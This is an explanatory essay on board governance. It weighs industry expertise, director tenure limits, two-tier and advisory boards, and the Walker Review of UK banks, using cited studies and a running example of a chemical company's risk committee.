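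Industry knowledge also goes out of date. In the accruals analysis, only experience from the previous ten years made a significant difference, though older experience still mattered on another measure of misreporting risk. Executive experience helped more than experience as an outside director, as one would expect if outside directors learn less about the firms they serve.

*Industry expert directors* (Drobetz, von Meyerinck and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, reports that the link between industry experts on the board and firm value was stronger at firms with large investment programmes or large cash reserves, and during crises. It was weaker in fast-changing industries, including those that spend heavily on research. This is a problem for the proposal, because research-intensive firms are among the hardest for outsiders to understand. They may need experts most, but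 an expert's knowledge may also go out of date fastest there. If no company has run a reactor at such a high pressure, the retired executive's experience of older plants might even give him false confidence.

### The price of recruiting from the same industry

The most serious objection for risk oversight is that an industry expert may share management's assumptions. Firms seem to do well when their directors have similar backgrounds. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren found that firms performed better when their directors' skills had more in common, and Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja (2009) found that firms whose directors had more varied industry expertise were worth less. But performance and firm value may not reveal a hazard that the whole industry underestimates, so neither result answers the objection. A better answer is that the committee needs only one or two industry experts and can keep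 the former regulator to question the industry's assumptions.

Directors' career concerns create a different problem. A director who hopes for another job in the industry may not want a reputation for stopping projects. He may also act firmly for the wrong reasons. *Does Independent Industry Expertise Improve Board Effectiveness?*, which studies changes of chief executive at banks, raises the possibility that directors with industry connections dismiss a chief executive as a scapegoat to protect their own standing. One test of this is whether the bank performs better after the dismissal.

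Concern for their reputation can also make directors careful. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that outside directors lose seats on other boards after their firms misreport results. Retired people have less to gain from pleasing future employers, but their knowledge is older. Few candidates have recent experience but no prospect of working in the industry again.

Links to suppliers, customers and rivals can also affect a director's judgement. Dass and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest and leaks of confidential information to rivals. A director from the firm that makes the reactor vessel would know its weaknesses, but his employer would lose a sale if the committee rejected the project. He could leave the room for that vote, but then the committee would lose his knowledge when members most needed it. Someone who has left the supplier is a better choice, and in Drobetz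 and colleagues' tests, past industry jobs raised firm value, as current ones did.

The pool of candidates is small, partly because of the antitrust rules and partly because many executives have signed agreements not to work for competitors. Drobetz and colleagues cite a study by Garmaise that found such agreements at 70% of 500 firms. An earlier version of their paper, *Industry Expert Directors* (2014), offers some evidence that entrenched chief executives and a shortage of experts both keep firms from appointing more experts. Companies can widen the search to related industries or to nearby firms that are not competitors, and Wang and colleagues' instrument relies on the assumption that they do. But each expert takes a seat that could have gone to someone with, say, financial expertise, which Dass and colleagues count as a drawback.

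### Three candidates for the risk committee

A chemical company has one board seat to fill. The candidates are a retired executive from a rival, a professor who studies high-pressure reactions, and a former airline chief executive who has sat on several boards.

| | Retired executive of a rival | Professor | Former airline chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | Passes, unless he or the rival has had large recent dealings with the company | Passes, unless the company pays her substantial consulting fees | Passes |
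| Likely independence of mind | Knows enough to disagree, but may sympathise with people who run plants | Strong on the science if the company doesn't fund her research, weaker on commercial questions | Used to confronting executives, but may defer to engineers |
| Knowledge of the industry | Strong, though it ages after he retires | Patchy | Little |
| Knowledge of the technology | Good for processes he has run | Strong and up to date | Little |
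| Knowledge of this firm | None | None | None |

The professor could ask for the pressure and temperature readings from the hours before each interruption. She might recognise in them a runaway reaction that the retired executive could miss if his own plants ran at lower pressures. But if she has never worked in a plant, she may take the word "interruption" at face value and never ask for the readings. Zhu's *Two Essays on Corporate Governance* finds that professors on boards help firms to innovate through their scientific and engineering expertise. This is a reason to value their advice, but it is little evidence of how well they monitor hazards. OpenAI made a similar choice when it appointed a professor of machine learning to its board in 2024.

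The airline executive would probably ask for a list of every unplanned stop, because airlines expect their crews to report incidents. He needs no chemistry to ask this, and it might expose the shutdowns sooner than either specialist's questions would. But he could not judge the explanation he received.

The danger of relying on general experience is clearer when a director has never worked in the firm's industry. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) quotes a journalist's complaint that Credit Suisse had chosen the head of the drug company Roche as its vice-chairman. The bank ran into a liquidity crisis in March 2023, after a decade of poor governance and disappointing results. One appointment can't explain these problems. Hau and colleagues recommend that supervisors measure and report the competence of bank boards.

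The committee already has a banker, a regulator, a lawyer and a finance chief, so another generalist would add the least. The retired executive looks like the best choice if his old company ran similar reactors within the last ten years. If the process is new to the whole industry, the professor would be the better choice. Either would start with no knowledge of the pilot plant and would have to learn its history while serving on the board.

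## Does long service buy knowledge at the price of independence?

After several years on the chemical company's board, the rival's retired executive would know things that nobody could have told him at his interview, such as which engineers speak frankly, how the head of operations words bad news, and what the company did after its last unexplained stop. He would also know the chief executive well and would have voted several times to fund the pilot plant. If he decided that the reactor was unsafe, he would have to oppose people he liked and admit that his earlier votes were mistakes.

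*On Long-Tenured Independent Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that long service lets directors accumulate information about the firm's past and its responses to outside shocks, which helps the firm through crises. The post quotes William George, a Harvard Business School professor who served as an independent director on nine boards without industry-specific knowledge on any of them.

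### Directors who stay for fifteen or twenty years

Long service might show commitment and competence, or it might mean that directors have befriended management at the shareholders' expense. In *Length of Board Tenure and Outside Director Independence*, Vafeas (2003) tested both views by studying outside directors with at least twenty years on the board. These directors were almost twice as likely as others to work in a profession that he classed as affiliated with management. They were also more likely to sit on the committees that nominate directors and set pay. When one of them sat on the pay committee, the chief executive earned more, especially if the chief executive was powerful. Vafeas concluded that firms need term limits.

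Dou, Sahgal and Zhang (2015), in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They found that independent directors of S&P 1500 firms who had served for fifteen years or more attended more meetings and took on more committee work. *In praise of holding on to your board members*, an article in UNSW BusinessThink, which is published by the researchers' university, reports that one more long-serving director on the pay committee was associated with about 3.2% less pay for the chief executive. Having one on the audit committee was associated with a chance of intentional misreporting about 25% lower than at firms with none there. Firms with more long-serving directors were also quicker to dismiss chief executives for poor results, and made fewer but better acquisitions.

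The two studies therefore disagree about pay, and neither measured firm value in these tests. One likely reason for the disagreement is that they studied different directors. Vafeas published before the stock exchanges' new independence rules took effect, when more outside directors had business ties to the firm. Some of his long-serving directors may have been close to management from the start, in which case a term limit would not have addressed the underlying problem. Dou and colleagues looked only at independent directors, and their lower threshold for long service included those with fifteen to twenty years on the board.

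Both studies also have a selection problem. A director who has served fifteen years is one the firm chose to keep, perhaps because she was good at the job or because she caused no trouble.

Masulis, Wang and colleagues, in *Directors Older and Wiser or Too Old to Govern*, found that older independent directors attend fewer meetings and are less likely to serve on key committees. This doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, because age is separate from length of service, and an older director can be new to the firm.

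### Why firm value peaks at an average of about ten years

In *Zombie Board*, Huang and Hilary (2018) compared the average years of service of each firm's outside directors with the firm's Tobin's Q a year later, using 2,222 S&P 1500 firms from 1998 to 2010. Q rose with average service up to about ten years and then fell, though it changed little between eight and eleven years. The sample mean was 8.2 years.

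The pattern held in comparisons of each firm with itself over time, but the differences are small. As average service rises from five years to seven, predicted Q rises from 1.697 to 1.720. Q was about 0.04 lower for boards with less service than those in the flat stretch, and about 0.08 lower for boards with more.

New boards do worse when the firm is hard to understand. Huang and Hilary gauged this difficulty with the analyst-based measures that Duchin and colleagues used. Boards with an average tenure of eight years or less did significantly worse in every test at firms that analysts found hard to follow, but no worse than other boards at firms that were easy to follow, as one would expect if directors need years to learn a complicated business.

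Long-serving boards did about equally badly at complicated and simpler firms. The results suggest that a complicated firm loses more from an inexperienced board, but they don't show that it can safely keep its directors longer. Long service did more damage at firms whose chief executive was powerful from having founded the firm, chaired its board or held the job for a long time.

Poorly performing firms may struggle to recruit and so keep their long-serving directors, which would make long service look harmful. To get around this problem, Huang and Hilary examined 151 sudden deaths of outside directors. Over three days, the share price fell by 1.4% relative to the market when the death moved the board's average service away from ten years, and rose by 1% when it moved the average towards ten. Difficulty in recruiting can't easily explain that difference. But if investors welcome the loss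 of a long-serving director from a long-serving board, they may be reacting to that director's closeness to the chief executive rather than to the length of service.

The quality of the firm's financial reporting, acquisitions and pay decisions followed the same curve. Of these, reporting quality is closest to risk oversight, but this research didn't measure accidents. The data also can't be used to separate loyalty to the chief executive from attachment to one's own past decisions. The retired executive, for example, could dislike the chief executive and still defend a pilot plant he had voted for three times.

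Boards with the same average tenure can differ greatly. If three directors have served eighteen years and five have served five, the average is just under ten. Dou and colleagues would count three long-serving directors on this board, while Huang and Hilary would place it at the peak. Mixed boards may also be safer, since a high average did less harm where directors' tenures varied more.

### Losing the seat or losing the label

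A company that adopts its own term limit forces a director off the board after a fixed time. The main official rules mostly let her stay past their time limit but stop the company from calling her independent.

The UK Corporate Governance Code lists more than nine years on the board among the circumstances "likely to impair, or could appear to impair" independence. White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024) shows that the latest revision, which applies to accounting years starting in 2025 or later, kept this criterion. Under the code's "comply or explain" approach, a board may still call such a director independent if it gives a clear explanation. The code is stricter about the chair, who should not stay in that post more than nine years after first joining the board, though the company may extend this for a limited time.

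Singapore also used to let directors count as independent after nine years if shareholders approved in two votes, one open to all shareholders and one that excluded the directors, the chief executive and their associates. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *SGX RegCo to consult on hard coding nine year cap on tenure*, the regulator expected companies to use this process sparingly, but they used it for 70% of the 391 long-serving independent directors due for re-election. The exchange abolished it in 2023.

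Hong Kong followed with HKEX's *Review of Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rules* (2024), in which the exchange adopted a nine-year cap on independent directors' tenure. Howse Williams, a law firm, reports in its own *Review of Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rules* that the cap counts years served as an independent director, and that companies complained they would lose the knowledge and experience of long-serving directors. The exchange kept the cap but doubled the transition period to six years.

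| | United Kingdom | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that counts | Years since first appointment to the board | All years as a director, including as an executive | Years as an independent director |
| What happens after nine years | The board must justify calling the director independent | The director loses the label at the next annual meeting | The director loses the label |
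| Way back | An explanation is enough | None, even after leaving the board | May return after three years away |
| In force | Now | Since annual meetings for financial years ending on or after 31 December 2023 | No majority of long-serving independents from 2028, and none at all from 2031 |

In both Singapore and Hong Kong, a director who reaches the tenure limit can stay on the board. SGX, the Singapore exchange, says the director must either resign or accept redesignation as non-independent. Simmons & Simmons' *HKEX announces consultation conclusions on Corporate Governance Code* describes the same option in Hong Kong, where the company may redesignate the director as an ordinary non-executive.

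Other markets have different rules. In France a director stops counting as independent after twelve years, and Huang and Hilary cite a European Commission recommendation of at most three terms, or twelve years. ISS-Corporate's *Experience or Independence* reports a six-year limit in South Korea. Australia considered a nine-year guideline and dropped it.

Neither American law nor the stock exchanges' independence tests set such a limit. Jones Day's *Director Tenure* (2014) reports that some large investors have added length of service to their concerns. In a survey that Huang and Hilary cite, 74% of investors considered long service a problem. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises shareholders on how to vote, began counting more than nine years as excessive in its governance ratings.

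Under the UK code, only independent non-executives should sit on the audit committee or on a separate risk committee that takes over its work on risk. A board that keeps a long-serving director but stops classing him as independent may therefore lose his knowledge on those committees. If the chemical company were British, the retired executive could stay on the board after nine years, but he would lose his committee vote on the reactor's safety unless the board explained why he was still independent. The company could still invite him to committee meetings to ask questions.

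Relabelling him can also leave the board with too few independent directors. Under the code, at least half the directors, not counting the chair, should be independent. If four of the eight directors besides the chair are independent, relabelling one leaves three. To get back to half, the company would have to add two independent directors or replace him with one, and many boards would find it simpler to replace him.

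The best argument against a fixed nine-year limit is that directors don't suddenly lose their independence after nine years. But without a fixed limit, the board must decide whether a colleague is still independent, and its members have usually worked with her for years. Singapore's experience suggests that companies will nearly always find a reason to conclude that she is. The case for flexibility is strongest where the business is hard to learn, and the Walker Review advised British banks to keep some directors beyond nine years.

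### How many informed years a limit leaves

Boards meet four or five times a year on average, so a director who needs three years to understand a complicated firm will have attended about a dozen meetings by then. The three years are an assumption, since none of these studies measured learning time directly. The retired executive's service under a nine-year limit would look like this:

- **Years 1 to 3.** He learns the plants, the people and the reporting system, and relies on management to explain them.
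- **Years 4 to 9.** He can question what he reads, and has six years in which to do so.
- **After year 9.** He loses the label, and perhaps the seat, and his successor starts again at year 1.

On a committee of six whose members join at regular intervals and serve nine years each, two would still be learning at any time if the firm took three years to understand. If it took six years, four would still be learning and only two would know the firm well enough to challenge management.

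A term limit also lowers a board's average tenure. If directors join at regular intervals and all serve the full term, a nine-year limit produces an average of four and a half years, and a twelve-year limit produces an average of six. Both are well below the eight to eleven years at which Huang and Hilary found the highest firm value. To average ten years, directors would have to serve about twenty. Outside their paper, Dou and his co-researchers told UNSW BusinessThink that 21 years was probably the best length of service for a director. That would produce an average of about ten and a half years, which is within Huang and Hilary's range.

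So the American evidence gives little support to the idea that firm value peaks at nine years of service. But the differences in value were small, and shareholders' gains are weak evidence of whether a long-serving director would still stop a dangerous project.

The calculation changes if the chemical company replaces its process every few years. Suppose the retired executive joins just as a new process starts. He still needs three years to understand that one. Each later process might take him another three years, or only one if his knowledge of the people and the plant helps.

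| How often the process changes | Time to learn each later process | Informed years under a nine-year limit | Informed years under a twelve-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 6 | 9 |
| Every 4½ years | 3 years | 3 | 3 |
| Every 4½ years | 1 year | 5 | 7 |
| Every 3 years | 3 years | 0 | 0 |
| Every 3 years | 1 year | 4 | 6 |

If each process takes a director as long to learn as it lasts, he never catches up, and a longer term limit only gives him more time to grow attached to management. Longer service helps only if some of what he learned carries over to the next process. Knowing that the head of operations softens bad news would still be useful with a new reactor, but knowing the old reactor's safe temperatures might mislead him. Similarly, Drobetz and colleagues found that industry experience is worth less in fast-changing industries.

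Where technology changes quickly, a company therefore gains more by helping directors learn faster than by letting them serve longer. Hong Kong now requires most first-time directors to complete 24 hours of training within eighteen months of appointment. The topics include directors' duties, the listing rules, risk management and industry trends, most of which would be the same at any listed company. To understand this firm's reactor, the retired executive would need time at the pilot plant with its engineers, and again each time the process changed.

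## Do two-tier boards and separate advisory bodies remove the conflict?

Training and site visits help directors understand what the company shows them, but don't change the chief executive's reason for withholding information. In the friendly-board model, he withholds it because the people who advise him can also overrule him. A company could instead give the advising and the power to overrule to different people. At the chemical company, the chief executive might discuss the emergency shutdowns freely with three retired engineers who have no vote. The risk committee would keep its power to stop the reactor but would have to learn about the pilot plant in other ways.

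Large German and Austrian companies commonly have a two-tier board, in which a management board runs the firm and a separate supervisory board oversees it. American companies have a unitary board but give much of the monitoring to committees of outside directors. Some companies also set up an advisory board with no formal power.

### The friendly-board model with two tiers

Adams and Ferreira extend their model to a two-tier board, in which supervisors monitor the chief executive and others advise him. In this version, making the supervisors more independent does not harm shareholders. The advisers cannot overrule the chief executive, so he has no reason to stop talking to them when the supervisors become tougher. But Adams and Ferreira also find that a unitary board can reach the best outcome more often, because that outcome requires monitors who are both independent and fully informed,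 and the chief executive has no reason to inform supervisors who do not advise him.

The earlier worked example helps to show why. Suppose the advisers tell the supervisors nothing, and uninformed supervisors leave the decision to the chief executive. The friendly unitary board, with independence of 0.42, always has the facts but seldom opposes him. Fully independent supervisors oppose him more readily but learn the facts only half the time. The advice is equally good in both cases, and shareholders' expected loss is almost identical, at 0.0183.

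Under these assumptions, shareholders do better with a two-tier board if the supervisors' chance of learning the facts from their own sources, 1 − c, exceeds I′, the highest independence at which the chief executive will still inform a unitary board. If supervisors could learn the facts only one time in ten, shareholders would do better with the friendly unitary board. They would also do better with a unitary board if the chief executive cared little about control, because he would then inform even a fully independent one.

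### How German supervisors learn about the firm

Germany's Stock Corporation Act forbids anyone from sitting on both boards of the same company. The management board must report to the supervisory board on planned business policy at least once a year, on the state of the business at least once a quarter, and on major transactions early enough for the supervisory board to comment on them. The supervisory board can demand a further report at any time, and it can inspect the company's books or hire an expert to do so. It may not run the company, but certain kinds of transactions require its consent.

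These powers are stronger than the NYSE audit committee's duty to "discuss" risk policies. If the chemical company were German, its supervisory board could insist on approving any new process and could ask for the pilot plant's logs. But the board would have to think to ask for the logs, because the management board writes the regular reports.

The chair of the supervisory board usually hears the most because he talks to the chief executive between meetings, while the other members depend largely on board papers. Large German companies also have employee representatives on the supervisory board, who hold a third of the seats at most companies with more than 500 employees in Germany and half at those with more than 2,000. A representative from the pilot plant might have been on shift during an "interruption". Such a member has firm-specific knowledge that did not come through the management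 board, but he may also want the jobs that the new reactor would create.

Supervisory boards may use their powers late, as happened at the payments company Wirecard. In October 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported evidence of invented sales, the supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the company's reported revenue, and Wirecard collapsed two months later. A 2021 law allowed audit committee members at listed companies to question the heads of certain departments directly, through the committee's chair. The committee must tell the management board that it has done so, which may discourage department heads from saying much.

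Under Germany's corporate governance code, the supervisory board advises the management board as well as supervising it. The German system separates managing the company from overseeing it, but the same people still advise and monitor. A German chief executive who wants the supervisors' advice therefore has the same reason as an American one to be careful about what to tell them.

### The case for one room

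*A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (Walker, 2009), known as the Walker Review, considered two-tier boards after the 2008 banking crisis and rejected them. It argued that supervisory board members do not generally get management information as good or as timely as non-executives on a unitary board need. It also objected that the two boards meet separately, so executives and non-executives cannot pool their knowledge in discussion. Walker wanted executives to present a major proposal and then face disciplined challenge before the board decided.

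Walker based his judgement on more than 180 written submissions and on talks with directors, shareholders and others, many of whom knew the British system best, rather than on a measured comparison. His preface also gives reason to doubt that board form matters much. Banks in the same market, under the same regulators, had "massively different outcomes", which he attributed to how they were run. British banks generally had unitary boards, which did not prevent some of them from failing.

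Putting executives and outside directors on the same board does not guarantee candour either. The chemical company's head of operations could report on the reactor to a unitary board and still call the shutdowns "interruptions". However, an outside director could question him on the spot, and another executive might correct him.

### A laboratory test

*Board Structures Around the World* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2008) extended the 2003 experiment on outsiders' vetoes to test whether two-tier boards make different decisions from one-tier boards. Groups of seven students decided whether to accept a project. The insiders drew a chip from a bucket to learn whether the project was good or bad, with equal chances of each. The outsiders knew only the odds.

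Insiders earned at least $2.70 if the group accepted a project and at most $1.80 if the group rejected it, so they gained from accepting even a bad one. Outsiders earned about $2.10 from accepting a good project, $0.30 from accepting a bad one and $1.50 from rejecting either, so they did better to reject if they had to guess. Insiders also faced a one-in-five chance of losing $0.75 in some cases, such as when their votes were split.

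On a unitary board, all seven talked together and voted at the same time. On a two-tier board, four insiders voted first. If they approved the project, one of them reported the vote to three outsiders and answered their questions, and the outsiders then decided whether to block it. Each session lasted ten rounds. These are the results when the groups changed after every round:

| Board | Members | Groups made the best decision for the firm | All insiders voted against a bad project |
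|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary, outsider majority | 3 insiders, 4 outsiders | 93.3% of rounds | 28 of 33 |
| Unitary, one insider | 1 insider, 6 outsiders | At least 93.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Two-tier | 4 insiders, 3 outsiders | 80% | 19 of 34 |
| Unitary, insider majority | 4 insiders, 3 outsiders | 61.7% | 3 of 28 |

The two-tier board blocked bad projects almost as well as the unitary board with an outsider majority, but it rejected more good ones. Gillette and colleagues conclude that two-tier boards are too cautious for firms with many good investment opportunities.

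In theory, these two boards should have behaved alike. The two-tier groups made the best decision less often, which Gillette and colleagues attribute to differences in how members communicated and the order in which they acted. This somewhat supports Walker's argument for joint discussion. But the two-tier groups also had more insiders, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of joint discussion.

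The experiment doesn't show whether separate advisers make a chief executive more candid, because the outsiders had no expertise to offer and could not investigate. They could only approve or block. The bias against investment would also matter less for a reactor than for an ordinary project, since the group's payoffs did not count effects on people such as the residents of the nearby town.

Students playing for a few dollars may also behave differently from directors with careers and friendships at stake. Gillette and colleagues defend the comparison by citing experiments in which professionals behaved much like students. But one result suggests that relationships matter. When the same seven people stayed together for all ten rounds, unitary boards with an insider majority made much better decisions because their insiders pushed through fewer bad projects. The other boards changed little.

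### Firms that can choose

French companies have been free to choose between a unitary and a two-tier board since 1966. In *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*, Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014) found that firms with severe information asymmetry tended to choose a unitary board. Firms whose insiders had more scope to benefit at shareholders' expense, for example by selling company assets cheaply to a business they own, tended to choose two tiers. Chief executive departures were also more strongly linked to poor performance at two-tier firms, which suggests closer monitoring.

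Belot and colleagues regard this as broadly consistent with Adams and Ferreira's model. Shareholders need a board that the chief executive will talk to when supervisors have little chance of finding things out for themselves, but may put monitoring first when he could easily enrich himself. An earlier version of the study, *Lessons from The French Exception*, also reports that firms already well monitored by financial markets and institutions were less likely to have two-tier boards.

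The evidence on dismissals is mixed. *Ownership structure and board characteristics as determinants of CEO turnover* examined the largest listed French firms from 1994 to 2001 and found, contrary to other evidence, that two-tier boards were less likely than single-tier boards to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Differences in sample or period might explain the conflict. The finding about which firms choose each type of board is a better test of the theory than the dismissal evidence, because the theory is mainly about who gets information.

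Firms in other European countries have also gained the choice between one-tier and two-tier boards. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Elective Corporate Governance* (2024), the two-tier form then gradually declined, and the firms that kept it tended to be larger. Firms that switched did not perform better than those that kept their original model. The post also cautions that board choice is often endogenous, so similar performance doesn't show that either form would suit every firm. Gelter and Siems (2026) note in *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe* that little research explains why companies choose one form over the other.

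None of these comparisons measures accidents or other hazards. But the French firms with the worst information problems tended to avoid two-tier boards, which is at least a reason not to assume that such a board would solve an information problem at a company like the chemical firm.

### Committees that leave the insiders out

A unitary board can separate monitoring from advising without creating a second board. At NYSE companies, only independent directors may sit on the committees that oversee the accounts, executive pay and board nominations. The full board, which includes insiders, does most of the advising, but the same independent directors have to find time for both.

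Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg*, studied the effects of that overlap at S&P 1500 firms from 1998 to 2006. They classed a board as "internally busy" if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three monitoring committees. These boards monitored better. They paid executives less excess compensation, their firms' reported profits showed fewer signs of manipulation, and their chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor performance.

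Busy boards also seem to have given worse advice. When their firms announced acquisitions, share-price returns were 1.5 percentage points lower than those of other firms. Tobin's Q was also lower, by about 2 points at firms that needed little strategic advice and by about 12 points at firms that needed a lot. A version published in 2011 as *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* makes the same argument. Faleye and colleagues suggest appointing more independent directors, shrinking the committees or spreading the assignments more evenly.

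They also found that Q rose with the number of independent directors who sat on none of the three committees, but only if those directors had served for more than a year. Directors who are free to advise may still need time to learn the business. Firms that free a few directors from committee work probably have larger boards and perhaps better managers, so the directors' advice may not explain all of the link.

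Committees may also affect what insiders say. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee*, report that committees made up entirely of outside directors held 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010. Their argument uses Aghion and Tirole's (1997) distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. An executive who sits on a committee has formal authority and therefore a reason to share what he knows. If the committee only invites him to speak, his information is his main means of influence, and he may withhold or slant it to steer the members towards the decision he wants.

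At the chemical company, the head of operations attends the risk committee by invitation and cannot vote. On this account, having no vote gives him more reason to use the word "interruptions". But his reputation also depends on the reactor, so a vote would not necessarily make him candid.

Adams and colleagues found that as outsider-only committees did more of a board's work, the market reacted less favourably when the board's outside directors disclosed that they had bought shares, and those purchases later performed worse. This suggests that the directors knew less about the firm. Ravina and Sapienza found weak evidence in the other direction, that audit committee members learn from their work. Both findings could hold if committee members learn more about the accounts while the whole board learns less about the firm.

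A larger role for outsider-only committees was also associated with worse acquisitions and lower firm value. Using the increase around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a benchmark, Adams and colleagues estimate that Tobin's Q fell by 2.49% when the committees' role is measured by meetings, but by only 0.45% when it is measured by their stated responsibilities. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. An early draft, *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (2015), linked more active boards to worse performance, especially where independent directors had fewer meetings with insiders.

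Committees can also concentrate power among a few directors. An executive committee can act for the whole board between meetings and often includes the chief executive. Vafeas and Vlittis (2019), in *Board executive committees, board decisions, and firm value*, found that firms with such committees had lower market values and attributed this partly to information costs. Other directors may learn about a decision only after the committee has made it.

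These studies measure pay, accounts, acquisitions and firm value, so they don't show whether an outsider-only committee is better or worse at stopping a dangerous project. Adams and colleagues accept that regulators may have to trade some firm value for fewer corporate failures. An industrial company has some room to experiment, because the NYSE's rules on independent membership don't cover a separate risk committee. The chemical company could give one insider a vote on that committee and keep an outsider majority, the mix that did well in laboratory experiments.

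### Advisers without a vote

A scientific advisory board comes closer than a German supervisory board to the model's separation of advising from monitoring. Drug and biotechnology companies often have one, usually made up of professors whom management chooses and pays. Members comment on the research, sign confidentiality agreements and have no vote on the company's decisions. They generally have no duty to monitor management unless their contracts create one.

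An advisory board has practical advantages where technology changes quickly. The professor of high-pressure reactions whom the chemical company considered for its risk committee could advise the committee without becoming a director. Her consulting fees would no longer matter, because she would not need to count as independent. If the company changed its process, it could replace her with a specialist in the new one without changing the risk committee's membership.

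The chief executive would also have less to fear from her. He could show her the pilot plant's logs, and she might recommend a larger safety margin. But if he rejected her advice, she would have no power to insist, and the risk committee could approve the reactor without learning that she had warned against it.

A review by eminent scientists might even make the committee more willing to approve the reactor, because directors may assume that the scientists found nothing wrong. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, so a favourable summary of the advisers' views could reassure the committee about both the reactor and its own legal position. If management writes that summary, the committee still depends on management's account of the risks.

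The chief executive was willing to talk to the advisers because they could not use what he said against him. The obvious remedy is for them to report directly to the committee, but if everything he tells them reaches it, he has the same reason to hold back as he would with a unitary board, and separating the two bodies gains him nothing.

A narrower reporting rule would preserve more of the chief executive's candour with the advisers. The company could require advisers to tell the committee about emergency shutdowns, injuries and any safety recommendation that management rejects, and keep their other conversations confidential. The committee could also question the advisers each year without executives present. Any sensible safety policy would already require the chief executive to report shutdowns, so he would lose little by discussing them with the advisers. He might still avoid asking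 them for a safety recommendation that he expected to reject.

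## Why did reviews of bank failures rank experience above formal independence?

A reporting rule can get facts to a committee, but its members must still understand them and question executives about them. In February 2009, after the British government had rescued several banks, the Prime Minister asked Sir David Walker to find out why their boards had failed to do this. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker concluded that the main faults lay in how directors behaved rather than in how boards were organised. Many boards had skipped the step in which directors are supposed to challenge executives' plans before approving them.

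Walker thought bank boards needed non-executives (the British term for outside directors) who would give more time and understand the business. He wrote that financial industry experience combined with independence of mind would be "much more relevant" for this than less experience combined with formal independence.

Walker did not apply this ranking to every company. A drug company's board decides how much to spend on a research programme and can control that spending over several years. A bank's exposure can change within days as markets move, without the board approving anything. A drug company's failure mainly hurts its shareholders and perhaps its large creditors, but a big bank's failure can damage the whole economy and leave taxpayers to cover the losses. Walker therefore wanted more industry experience on bank boards, especially where the bank took large risks or traded complicated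 instruments.

By these criteria, the chemical company falls between the two. Like a drug company's board, its board controls spending on the project, but a reactor explosion would harm people who never invested in the company.

### What Walker proposed

The Combined Code, then the UK's governance code, expected half the board to be independent. A bank that appointed a retired executive who failed the independence criteria might therefore have to add another independent director. British banks already had a median of 16 directors, against an average of 10 at the hundred largest listed companies, and Walker thought that 10 to 12 was about right. He advised banks to break the independence guideline and explain why, and asked shareholders to accept a good explanation.

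Walker's main example was former executives. The code did not count them as independent until five years after they had left, and many did not want to join a rival they had spent years competing against, so much of their experience was lost to the industry. Walker remarked that banks whose former chief executive had become chair seemed to have done relatively well, though he gave no figures. A former executive is one of the few outsiders who brings firm-specific knowledge from the start, but may also have approved some of the loans the board should question.

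Walker wanted banks to be readier to keep useful directors beyond nine years, and he had several proposals for helping all non-executives learn:

- **Time.** Non-executives at major banks typically gave about 25 days a year. Walker proposed a minimum of 30 to 36 days for several of them, and about two-thirds of the chair's working time. An earlier draft had set the minimum more broadly, and investors and company secretaries objected that it would exclude foreign directors and serving chief executives.
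- **Training.** Each non-executive should have a personal programme, which the chair would review every year. Some banks also had a senior executive mentor each new director, and Walker passed this on as a useful practice.
- **Support.** Staff inside the bank, perhaps in the company secretary's office, should help non-executives with their questions. Walker thought that regular use of outside advisers would cause needless friction with executives, except on the bank's appetite for risk.

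Even 36 days is only about one working day in seven. Walker rejected full-time non-executives because someone always present might get in the executives' way. A drawback of the mentoring is that new directors would learn about the bank from someone whose work they are supposed to question.

His proposals on risk did more to give the board its own source of information. He wanted each large bank to have a board risk committee, separate from its audit committee, and a chief risk officer independent of the units that took the risks. The officer could report day to day to the chief executive or finance chief, but would also report to the committee and could go directly to its chair. Removing the officer would require the board's agreement, and the board's chair or pay committee would approve the officer's salary.

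In the friendly-board model, such an officer makes directors more likely to learn the facts without the chief executive's help. At the chemical company, this would be a head of safety who could call the risk committee about the emergency shutdowns and whom the head of operations could not dismiss. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2011) found that, in the 2007–08 crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. However, well-run banks may have been more likely to adopt the arrangement.

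Walker admitted that he had little research to go on. His advisers told him that studies of non-executives gave "little evidence-based guidance", and he found no mix of executives and outsiders that had consistently done better in the crisis. Some people had told him that part-time directors could never understand a bank's risks well enough to be useful and should leave risk decisions to executives. He replied that banks run by long-entrenched executives with little outside input appeared to have fared worse than banks where directors could challenge the executives. He published no comparison of banks to support this impression.

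### Bank losses and independent boards

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries, each with assets above $10 billion. They compared the make-up of each board at the end of 2006 with shareholders' returns from January 2007 to September 2008, when the average American firm in the sample lost 32% of its value and the average European firm 33%. Firms with more independent boards had lower returns than others in the same country, after controlling for size, debt, type of business and returns in 2006.

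"Independent" here means only that the director was not a full-time employee. The study therefore compares outsiders with insiders and cannot test Walker's claim that experienced outsiders are better than formally independent ones.

Erkens and colleagues found that firms with more outside directors had not taken significantly more risk before the crisis, measured by how much their share prices moved and their estimated chance of default within a year. This does not support the view that ignorant outsiders let executives gamble. Firms with more institutional shareholders, such as mutual funds and pension plans, had taken more risk.

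Erkens and colleagues attribute the losses to what outside directors did after the crisis started. Of the 296 firms, 57 sold new shares to raise capital, and firms with more outside directors raised more. Without these 57 firms, the link between outside directors and poor returns was no longer significant.

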